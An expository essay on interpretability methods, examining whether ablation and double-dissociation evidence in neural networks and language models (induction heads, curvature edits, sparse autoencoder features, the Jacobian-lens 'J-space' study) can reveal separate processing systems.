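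David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) examined a similar double dissociation in an artificial network that had no such parts. According to Bullinaria, the network had learned to read 40 words aloud. Its 32 letter units fed 10 hidden units, which fed 98 units for features of meaning, and these led to pronunciation. Ten "clean-up" units, connected in a loop with the meaning units, helped the network settle on the right meaning. Cutting connections between the letter units and the hidden units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete ones.

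*Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the loop and depended less on the connections from the letters. Damaging these two parts of the network had different effects, and Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call them modules. But a psychologist who inferred separate systems for concrete and abstract words would have been wrong, because both kinds of word used both parts, though to different degrees.

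The same mistake is possible with hybrid models. Suppose one ablation impairs extended reasoning more and another impairs direct answers more. The first might have removed heads that retrieve information from far back in the text, and the second might have removed MLP neurons that supply facts. Both modes need both, but thinking mode has more text to search. The researcher would have found two real parts, but neither would be a thinking system or a direct-answer system.

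Chance can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism that seemed to show them. They were the tails of a bell curve, because random damage leaves a few networks unusually bad at one task and a few unusually bad at the other. Even in the network that read concrete and abstract words, random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. Someone who tries thousands of combinations of attention heads and reports the most striking pair runs the same risk. They can avoid it by selecting the heads on one set of data and testing them on another.

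Small networks are especially prone to such accidents, because a single unit can matter a lot. Bullinaria and Chater found that the apparent double dissociations disappeared when they made their networks larger. However, Bullinaria later obtained one in a network of 100 hidden units that spread its processing widely. The network had learned 200 items that followed a rule and 20 exceptions, which appeared roughly 30 times as often. Regularity and frequency both protect an item from damage, but at different rates. The network lost mostly regular items under light damage and mostly exceptions under heavy damage. Bullinaria produced a full crossover by choosing suitable amounts of two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections. This took careful balancing, but it is a good reason to use the same kind of ablation on both parts and to report results for several amounts of damage.

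Bullinaria also credits Dunn and Kirsner (1988) with showing that the inference from double dissociation to separate modules is not justified in general. One weakness of the inference is its assumption that more of a resource never lowers a score. This assumption fails in Hunyuan-A13B, where extended reasoning raised the score on competition mathematics and lowered the score on using software tools. Two lesions that affect the same variable could therefore produce a double dissociation. If one variable set how much the model reasons, a lesion that turned it down would impair mathematics and spare tool use, and a lesion that turned it up would do the reverse.

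A double dissociation can even separate two copies of the same function. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to do two additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each. They froze the weights and trained a mask, a list of which weights to keep, to find a set sufficient for each sum. Then they removed each set in turn. These are the results for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network:

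| | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Without the weights for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| Without the weights for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

If the intact network scored 100 per cent on both, the DDI is 0.97, higher than any Saha and colleagues found. Yet both sets of weights perform addition, so they would not be two systems under Sherry and Schacter's definition, which requires different rules of operation.

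Csordás and colleagues concluded that how many weights two operations share depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. When networks learned to add and multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. The two modes of a hybrid model also use the same vocabulary for input and output. If the finding carries over from these small networks, the modes' circuits should overlap somewhat even if the modes perform different operations.

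The psychologist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not, in general, a reliable way to uncover cognitive structure. He would judge each case on its merits, together with other evidence. This is a reasonable standard for language models too, where researchers can also use patching, vary the amount of damage and run controls that are impossible in patients.

### When damage leaves no trace

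Ablation can also miss a real division. Suppose two parts can each perform a task, each fails 10 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent. Both fail together 1 per cent of the time. Removing either one raises the failure rate only to 10 per cent, so an experimenter who tests them separately may decide that neither matters. Removing both would show that the task depends on them.

A transformer can compensate for damage in other ways. Later layers read from the residual stream, so losing an earlier contribution changes their outputs, which may make up part of the loss. In thinking mode, the model can also correct mistakes in what it has already written. It has less room to do this when answering directly, so the same damage to the network may lower scores by different amounts in the two modes.

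Retraining an ablated model makes its results even harder to interpret. Bullinaria notes that networks can relearn quickly after damage. In cases like his crossover, where two factors have opposite effects, relearning can turn a double dissociation into a single one, or the reverse. Researchers who want to know what a part did before the damage should therefore test the model before retraining it. An ablated language model's weights stay fixed until someone retrains it, but a patient's brain may start to recover before the first test.

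### Two routes for copying text

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for a double dissociation between two ways of copying text. Earlier researchers had found attention heads, called induction heads, that copy a sequence one token at a time. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time, "ax", and makes that token more likely to come next. This works for any string, including nonsense, but it can't explain how a model translates a word, since the French and English versions may have different numbers of tokens.

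Feucht and colleagues proposed that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They took the idea from a theory of reading in which people can convert letters to sounds or go directly to a word's meaning. In 1966 Marshall and Newcombe described a patient who, after a brain injury, read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could still get meaning from written words but could no longer use their individual letters.

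To find the heads, the researchers scored every attention head in four models by activation patching. They began with a prompt that contained random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, then "w". In a corrupted version they replaced everything in the first half, so the model had nothing useful to copy. They took one head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w", and patched it from the original run into the corrupted one. They then measured how much this raised the probability of "ax", which comes two tokens later. With $c_2$ for the second token of the word, the concept score of head $h$ is

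$$\text{concept score}(h) = \text{average over words of } \big[P(c_2 \mid h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{no patch})\big].$$

A head that only copied the next token would have helped with "w", so a rise in "ax" suggests that the head carried the whole word. For the token score, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. Each average covered about a thousand items.

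Some heads might just copy lists of tokens, so Feucht and colleagues also measured the effect on the second of two random tokens. In every model, the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words. Attention patterns also supported the distinction. Heads with high token scores tended to attend to the next token to copy, while those with high concept scores tended to attend to the end of the next word, where models usually store its meaning. In Llama-2-7b, these correlations were 0.63 and 0.44.

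The next step was to damage the model. Each prompt listed ten words and then a parallel list for the model to complete, with the words translated into English, replaced by synonyms or antonyms, put in capitals or simply repeated. In one version the list contained nonsense made from random tokens. Feucht and colleagues tested 1,024 prompts per task. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over 1,024 unrelated documents. This removes whatever the head contributes about the particular prompt but, unlike setting the output to zero, keeps it at a typical value. They ablated increasing numbers of heads from the top of each ranking. In Llama-2-7b the results were as follows:

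| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The first two rows show a strong double dissociation, and the design avoids several of the problems above. The researchers ranked the heads on one task and tested them on others, so the result is unlikely to be a chance effect picked from many lesions. They also used the same kind of ablation throughout and varied the amount.

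The third row shows how redundancy can hide a division. A model can copy an English word token by token or by its meaning, so either set of heads is enough. If Feucht and colleagues had tested only ordinary English copying, they would have found no sign that the model had two routes.

With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it should have copied. It turned "in many cases" into "many times", dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8b, with the same number removed, rewrote a four-line Python loop as a one-line expression that did the same thing. These are individual examples rather than measured rates, and the other models' rewritten code was not equivalent to the original. Still, one would expect paraphrase from a model that has lost its verbatim route and kept the one for meaning.

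Patching separated concept heads from function vector heads, which ablation alone could not do. Function vector heads, which Todd et al. described in 2024, carry information about which task to perform. Translation needs both a meaning and a target language, so ablating either kind of head ruins it. When the researchers patched 80 concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, Llama-2-7b produced the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Patching function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one changed the output language to English and kept the meaning. However, a similar patch from the Spanish–Italian prompt did not make the model answer in Italian.

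### Where the two routes overlap

The two routes overlap. In every model, a few heads were in the top 64 of both rankings. In Llama-2-7b, the head with the third-highest token score also attended to the ends of words. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score was also the top function vector head. Ablating the "concept heads" in these models therefore removed a head that helps specify the task, which may account for some of the drop in translation performance.

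The separation was also weaker for words one token long, where the next token and the next word are the same. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads damaged nonsense copying too. Pythia-6.9b fit the pattern least well, because ablating its token heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as nonsense copying. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the others on at least 2 trillion, so its two routes may not yet have fully separated.

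Saved copies of OLMo from different stages of training offer some support for this idea. Several of its best concept heads had high token scores earlier in training, as though they had moved from one role to the other. The pattern was less clear in Pythia. If the pattern holds more widely, the number of separable routes depends on the stage of training, and a model could begin with one and end with two.

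These experiments show that ordinary training can give a transformer two sets of heads that fail separately, without anyone designing the division. However, neither route involves written reasoning, and the models were not hybrid. Both kinds of head search the earlier text for a match and copy something from it. Sherry and Schacter would not count two stores as separate systems if they differed only in content, and a critic could argue that token heads and concept heads differ only in what they copy. The best reply is that copying a meaning lets the model translate and paraphrase, which copying a token does not.

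### Separating memorisation from reasoning by curvature

Merullo and his colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a cut at the level of weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), they start from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Moving the weights of a trained model a small distance $\varepsilon$ in a direction $d$ raises the loss by roughly

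$$L(W + \varepsilon d) - L(W) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, d^{\top} H d,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. If $d^{\top} H d$ is large, even a small movement does a lot of harm. If it is close to zero, the direction is flat and the model tolerates the change.

Merullo and colleagues linked memorisation with low curvature when they averaged over many texts, whereas earlier work had linked memorised examples with high curvature. If a direction matters equally to 1,000 texts, with a curvature of 1 for each, its average curvature is 1. If another direction matters only for reciting one memorised text, with a curvature of 100 for that text and zero for the rest, its average is 0.1. Mechanisms that many texts share therefore have higher average curvature than those that serve individual texts.

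$H$ is far too large to compute for a language model, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix $W$ they collected the activations $a$ that entered it and the gradients $g$ at its output, which show how changes there would affect the loss. They then calculated

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}], \qquad H_W \approx G \otimes A.$$

Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ those of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$. The matrix $W$ is then a sum of components $u_i v_j^{\top}$, each with its own coefficient, and each component has an approximate curvature of $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the highest until they accounted for 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to MLP weights in three late layers of OLMo-2-7B, using about 20 million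 tokens of text to estimate the curvature. The edited model kept the following shares of its original scores:

| Kind of task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit nearly eliminated recitation and left logical reasoning intact. Its effect on factual recall was in between, and common facts survived better than rare ones. Accuracy hardly changed for relations such as a country's largest city, but it fell by 78 per cent for the chief executives of companies.

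Arithmetic unexpectedly suffered more than factual recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, the mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while the computer science score barely changed, from 26.1 to 26.3 per cent. The two scores started at similar levels, so the difficulty of the questions is unlikely to explain the difference.

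This division does not match the one between thinking mode and direct-answer mode. Extended reasoning contains both planning and arithmetic, which the edit separated. A hybrid model with the same damage might still break 47 × 86 into smaller products in thinking mode but get those products wrong, and it would probably get the direct answer wrong too. The result somewhat supports Yang and colleagues, whose method counts an immediate answer to a sum as knowledge. Merullo and colleagues are more cautious, because the model may have memorised many sums or may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use, and both would look flat on average.

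The result is also a single dissociation, although a graded one. The edit did some general harm too, raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) from 19.04 to 22.84. The opposite lesion would delete the components with high curvature and test whether recitation survived while reasoning failed. Recitation probably wouldn't survive, because it also requires the machinery used for nearly all text. In that case, memorisation would depend on both a separable part and the common machinery, while reasoning would depend mainly on the common machinery, an arrangement that no double dissociation could reveal.

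### Suppressing three features of thinking mode

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (August 2026) compares the two relevant conditions, thinking and direct answering, on the same mathematics problems. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek's R1, and made it answer directly by forcing its think block to stay empty. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 13 and concluded that thinking relies on a few intense features, while direct answering uses a broader set that changes with problem difficulty.

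The main problem with this comparison is that each mode had its own autoencoder. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, but one was trained on 108 million tokens of thinking and the other on 65 million tokens of direct answers. Batch size and the number of passes through the data also differed. The most active feature in the thinking dictionary, number 4416, responds to trial and error, as when the model writes "let's see". The most active one in the direct-answer dictionary, number 10770, responds to mathematical formatting. But feature numbers don't correspond across the dictionaries, so feature 4416 might represent a direction that is also active in direct answers. Some of the contrast between intense and diffuse activity could also come from the autoencoders themselves. A single dictionary trained on both modes would avoid these problems.

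The researchers also intervened on the model. They suppressed three of the most active thinking features, one at a time, while the model was writing inside its think block. Suppression multiplied a feature's activity by $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0.1 to 1. They reported these changes:

| Measure | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers still in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
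| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Variety of vocabulary | −63% | −37% | −42% |
| Self-monitoring phrases per 1,000 tokens | +34.17 | −19.38 | −4.33 |

The researchers interpret the longer output as compensation: the model keeps generating because it can't make progress. They also infer that reasoning and mathematical formatting share representations, because suppressing any of the three features damaged both. General damage would explain these results equally well. A model that repeats itself for five times the usual length may never reach the point where it should box an answer, and the repetitive prose would also lower the proportion of formulas in its output. Suppressing other features of similar strength would help distinguish these explanations. The opposite effects on self-monitoring phrases are more interesting because they suggest that the features do different things.

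The experiment can't show a double dissociation. That would require suppressing the thinking features in both modes, suppressing direct-answer features in both modes, and measuring accuracy in all four conditions. The researchers suppressed only the thinking features, only during thinking, and reported the effects on format, length and wording rather than accuracy. Even if the three features are essential to thinking, they may be just as essential to direct answers.

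### Separated activity without a lesion

Recordings of activity can show a much sharper division than any of these ablations. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, asked whether models keep language and arithmetic apart, as brain imaging suggests that people do. Their language texts were in five languages and included questions with numerical answers, such as the atomic number of hydrogen. Their arithmetic texts were short equations, some in digits and some in words. They trained a linear classifier on the activations at the last token of each text to distinguish the two groups.

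In Gemma-2-9b, the classifier was right on 100 per cent of held-out texts at every layer after the initial conversion of tokens into numbers. It distinguished equations in words from ordinary language as easily as it did equations in digits, so the symbols alone can't explain the result. But it also perfectly separated equations in digits from equations in words, and general texts from questions about numbers. If perfect separation were enough to establish two systems, each of them would also have to be counted as two.

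Word problems make the division harder to interpret. Solving one requires both language and arithmetic, but the classifier placed these problems in the language region at every layer, and a separate measure of distance showed that they formed their own cluster. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic occupies different regions depending on its format. But they took their measurements at the end of the question, before the model had written any working, so the results don't show whether its activity moves between the two regions as it solves the problem.

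Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention that harmed only language or only reasoning would be stronger evidence. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues, made in a different model, is half of such a test and suggests a different division. The edit lowered scores on bare two-digit sums and also broke the addition inside a word problem. Activations that a classifier can separate perfectly may therefore still depend on some of the same weights.

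## Deliberate and automatic processing within one forward pass

Thinking mode and direct-answer mode are hard to compare because they come with different text. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for deliberate and automatic processing inside a single forward pass, before the model has written any reasoning. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly with the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that the model reasons with a small set of internal representations that it could put into words, while much more processing happens automatically outside that set.

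Gurnee and colleagues took the idea from global workspace theory, which began with Bernard Baars. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The workspace can hold very little at a time, so information competes to enter it. Supporters of the theory identify entry into the workspace with conscious access. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has experiences, and the number of systems in the model doesn't depend on whether it does.

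### The Jacobian lens

To find representations that a model could put into words, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, written $h_{\ell,t}$, affects the final layer at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes this effect. The lens uses its average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

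The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, and within each passage it covers all pairs of an earlier position $t$ and a current or later position $t'$. To read an activation, the researchers replace all the remaining layers with the matrix $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, $W_U$ turns them into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

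Suppose, for example, that a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Strengthening the model's representation of a spider makes "8" more likely, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would partly label the representation "8". In other texts, the same representation might lead to words about webs or venom. But in all of them it makes the model more likely to say "spider", and averaging the Jacobians preserves this common effect while the others largely cancel out.

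The method also works on open models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies it to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The older logit lens, which omits $J_\ell$, first shows "spider" after layer 26. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words such as "legs" rank higher.

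The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Its output is also mostly noise in the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

The lens supplies one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which makes more vectors than the residual stream has dimensions. In the middle layers these vectors together span most of the stream, so nearly any activation is some combination of them. The useful question is whether an activation is a combination of only a few. With $v_i$ as the lens vector for token $i$, the researchers define the J-space at each layer as

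$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S} c_i v_i \;:\; |S|\le k,\; c_i\ge 0\Big\},$$

where $S$ is any choice of at most $k$ tokens and $k$ is usually no more than 25. The combinations are therefore sparse, because they use few vectors, and nonnegative, because they only add vectors and never subtract them.

If three lens vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and $k=1$, the J-space is three rays from the origin. This is not a linear subspace, which would have to contain the sum of any two of its points and the negative of each point. The sum of two points on different rays falls between those rays, and the negative of a point on one ray falls between the other two. For larger $k$, the rays become many-sided cones, but the same problem remains.

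Each lens vector runs across many neurons that also carry other information, so the J-space is not a set of neurons either. It also doesn't fit the hierarchy of maps that Saha and colleagues used, because no small, fixed block could hold vectors that together reach most of the dimensions. A search for two separate subspaces could therefore miss the J-space.

An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is the rest of the activation. The component is small. In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, and they never explain more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would.

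### Steps the model does not write down

To find out whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers swapped one concept for another. Let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The swap is

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the strengths of the two concepts, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same. After this swap, the model's answer to the question about web-spinning animals changed from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer.

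In 50 questions of this kind, each with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent. This suggests that the model uses the animal before it computes the number, and that the swaps don't work merely because the vector for "spider" already contains some "8".

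In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance. Across 90 questions, swapping this component changed the answer as intended 61 per cent of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28 per cent of the time. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

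Arithmetic is the clearest example of both kinds of processing in one pass. Given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", Sonnet 4.5 has to find 21, double it and add 7. Swapping out the lens vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, which suggests that the model does the first addition outside the J-space. The sum, 21, does appear there, along with "doubled". Changing "doubled" to "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. The model therefore seems to add 4 and 17 automatically and then use the sum in a chain of steps that researchers can read and redirect.

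### From Spanish to French

If two kinds of processing exist side by side, both might use the same fact, and changing the fact for one might leave the other alone. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language the text never named. They then replaced the lens vector for that language with another language's vector, at the positions of the question that went with the passage. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were as follows:

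| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The model's reports and inferences followed the swap in essentially every trial, while its continuations and its detection of intruding sentences hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often for all the tasks, so the tasks differed in whether the model used it.

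One limitation is that the swap left the passage unchanged, so the model's attention heads could still attend to the original Spanish when it continued the text. This could explain why the swap did not disrupt continuation, but it makes the other results more striking, because the same Spanish was available when the model answered "Victor Hugo", and that answer still followed the altered lens vector.

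A second experiment examined line length in characters, which language models track so that they can break the next line at a suitable point. When Sonnet 4.5 was simply continuing a passage, no number words appeared in the lens. When it was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered 46. When it had to give only the first letter of that number, they appeared at even more positions and it answered "F". Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties, at every position, changed these answers to 65 and "S" but didn't move the line breaks. The pattern held across 11 passages.

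The unchanged line breaks add little evidence by themselves, because swapping two nearly inactive vectors has almost no effect. The important finding is that the same information stays out of the J-space during a routine task but enters it when the model has to report or manipulate that information.

Instructions do not fully control what enters the J-space. When the prompt told the model not to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens about as often as when the prompt merely mentioned it. It appeared less often when the prompt said the concept was irrelevant. Some content therefore enters automatically, which makes the J-space a poor match for a purely deliberate system.

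### Suppressing the J-space

The swaps change one concept at a time. For a larger ablation, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active lens vectors at each position and removed the activation's component along each. They did not ablate the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

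Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It harmed the prediction of ordinary text much less, and where predictions changed, the model usually wrote something plausible but generic. For instance, it might miss the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. This resembles the default answers that Evans and Stanovich would expect when something interferes with working memory. The researchers also removed random directions for comparison on both measures.

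They then tested a wider range of tasks, using the undamaged Haiku 4.5 as a reference for what a smaller model can do:

| Result in Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near the undamaged score, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), choosing the odd one out, finding an answer in a supplied text, classifying sentiment, judging grammar |
| Well below the undamaged Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets |

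MMLU scores did not fall, which suggests that the ablation did not weaken the model generally. But the tasks whose scores fell also differ in format from those whose scores did not. In every task where performance held steady, the model could choose from a few options or copy from the prompt, whereas most of the others required it to produce its own words. The trivia score fell even though Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere class one-step factual recall as automatic. Damage to the vectors that help a model produce words could explain much of this pattern without any impairment to reasoning itself. Asking the trivia and two-step questions in multiple-choice form would help separate the explanations. This objection applies less to the language swap, because the model could still continue a passage, which requires it to produce its own words.

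### The missing reverse lesion

The selectivity and ablation experiments contain no reverse lesion, one that impairs automatic tasks but spares reports and flexible reasoning. Without it, the result is a single dissociation, which could arise if flexible tasks were easier to disrupt. In the language experiment, the reverse lesion would alter everything in the model's representation of Spanish except the J-space component. If the model then continued the passage in French but still called it Spanish, this result and the original one would form a double dissociation. The researchers swapped the non-J-space components in other experiments, but they measured the effect on reports and reasoning, not on automatic tasks.

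An experiment on naming and avoiding came closer. A sentence implied a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The model then had to name either that country or a different one. Across 63 such items, removing the implied concept's lens vector from the early part of the middle layers left naming almost unchanged but made the model fail to avoid the concept about five times as often. Suppressing a different concept of the same kind had much less effect. Removing the vector from later layers made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction.

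The task scores show a double dissociation, because the early lesion harms only avoidance and the late one harms only naming. But both lesions are within the J-space, and the late one can't harm avoidance, because avoidance requires saying the word less often. The result is good evidence that lens vectors do different jobs at different depths, but it provides little evidence about whether automatic processing could fail on its own.

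Activity, unlike damage, separates the lens's contents from the remainder in both directions. Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python made "python" much more active in the lens but hardly moved a probe of the remainder. Real Python moved the probe strongly. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the probe for tense by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

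A reverse lesion may be impossible in practice. The J-space gets its contents, such as the sum of 4 and 17, from processing outside it. Damage that stopped the model from recognising Spanish would therefore probably impair its reports about Spanish too. Saha and colleagues had the same difficulty when one task contained another.

### Comparison with the brain's workspace

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* at Anthropic's invitation. They see close parallels between the brain's workspace and the J-space, which holds what the model can report, has limited capacity, and makes its contents available to many parts of the network. They also describe important differences. The brain's workspace maintains its contents through loops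 of activity, whereas a forward pass runs in one direction, although successive layers or tokens may partly make up for this. Their theory also predicts special workspace neurons with long connections, concentrated in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, but the J-space has no neurons of its own.

Dehaene and Naccache consider this last difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously. It matters more for counting systems, because a stroke could destroy a population of workspace neurons, but no set of neurons in Claude corresponds to the J-space.

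They were also unsure whether entry into the J-space is all-or-none. In the brain, a stimulus that crosses the threshold of awareness sets off a sudden, widespread burst of activity called ignition. They proposed testing for this in a model by gradually strengthening a stimulus, such as by raising an image's contrast. If ignition occurs, early layers should respond gradually while the J-space switches on abruptly, and identical stimuli at the threshold should sometimes enter and sometimes not.

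Gurnee and colleagues later ran a related test on ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, $(1-\alpha)e_B+\alpha e_A$. They then measured how far the resulting activation $h$ lay along the line from the one for pure $B$ to the one for pure $A$:

$$s = \frac{(h-h_B)\cdot(h_A-h_B)}{\lVert h_A-h_B\rVert^2}.$$

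The value is 0 for pure $B$ and 1 for pure $A$. In early layers, it rose smoothly as $\alpha$ increased. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to hold readable content, it instead jumped from near 0 to near 1 as $\alpha$ increased. With the most ambiguous mixtures, the J-space component matched one country in most trials by about halfway through the network, while the remainder was still often between the two. A little deeper, the remainder also fell near one country or the other.

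This supports a real change in processing at that depth, but less clearly a special property of the J-space, since the same selection appears in the rest of the activation slightly later. The experiment also differs somewhat from the test that Dehaene and Naccache proposed. A mixture of France and China always gives the model a country to represent, so the experiment shows how the model selects between two contents, not whether a weak one enters the J-space at all.

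They also proposed giving the model two things to hold in mind at once, because people find this hard. The researchers asked it to copy a sentence while concentrating on two topics, such as citrus fruits and farm animals. When one topic appeared in the lens at a given token, the other also appeared 46 per cent of the time, close to the 53 per cent expected if the two appeared independently. When one of the tasks was to work out $3^2-2$, the overlap was only 9 per cent, compared with an expected 29 per cent. The answer still reached the top ranks of the lens somewhere in the response in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the calculation was the only extra task.

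Calculation competes with other contents, but the model can often avoid the conflict by using different tokens. Fewer separate ideas fit at once than the figure of 25 active vectors suggests. When the model read long lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that capacity is limited, but that it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of people.

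They also report preliminary results from a test in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. Ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. The test usefully complements the fourteen-task comparison because the answer format stays the same and only the gap between the two words changes.

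Anthropic published the commentary with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. The other is by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which matters because outsiders cannot inspect Claude's weights. The Gemma readouts in *J-Space* are a weaker check, since they show that the model represents a spider but not that it uses this representation to count the legs.

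### A distinct system or a shared format

A defender of two systems can cite connections between components as well as selective losses. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplify the outputs of individual neurons no more than random directions. Gurnee and colleagues also identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in these layers that best carry lens vectors from one position to another. Ablating these heads reduced the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations from 54 to 9 per cent, while ablating random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. Ablating the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads.

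This finding partly offsets the lack of dedicated neurons, because it shows that the J-space has some components that researchers can locate and damage. The evidence would be stronger if the study had also tested the model on the two-step questions and the language tasks with those heads removed.

On the one-system view, the J-space is a format in which a single network makes some of its information widely available. The line-length experiment fits this view well, because the same count controls line breaks in one task and enters the J-space in another. The neurons that carry lens vectors also carry the rest of the activation, and deliberate steps depend on automatic ones for their inputs. Even the connections could support either view, since any network would benefit from a common format that many of its parts could read.

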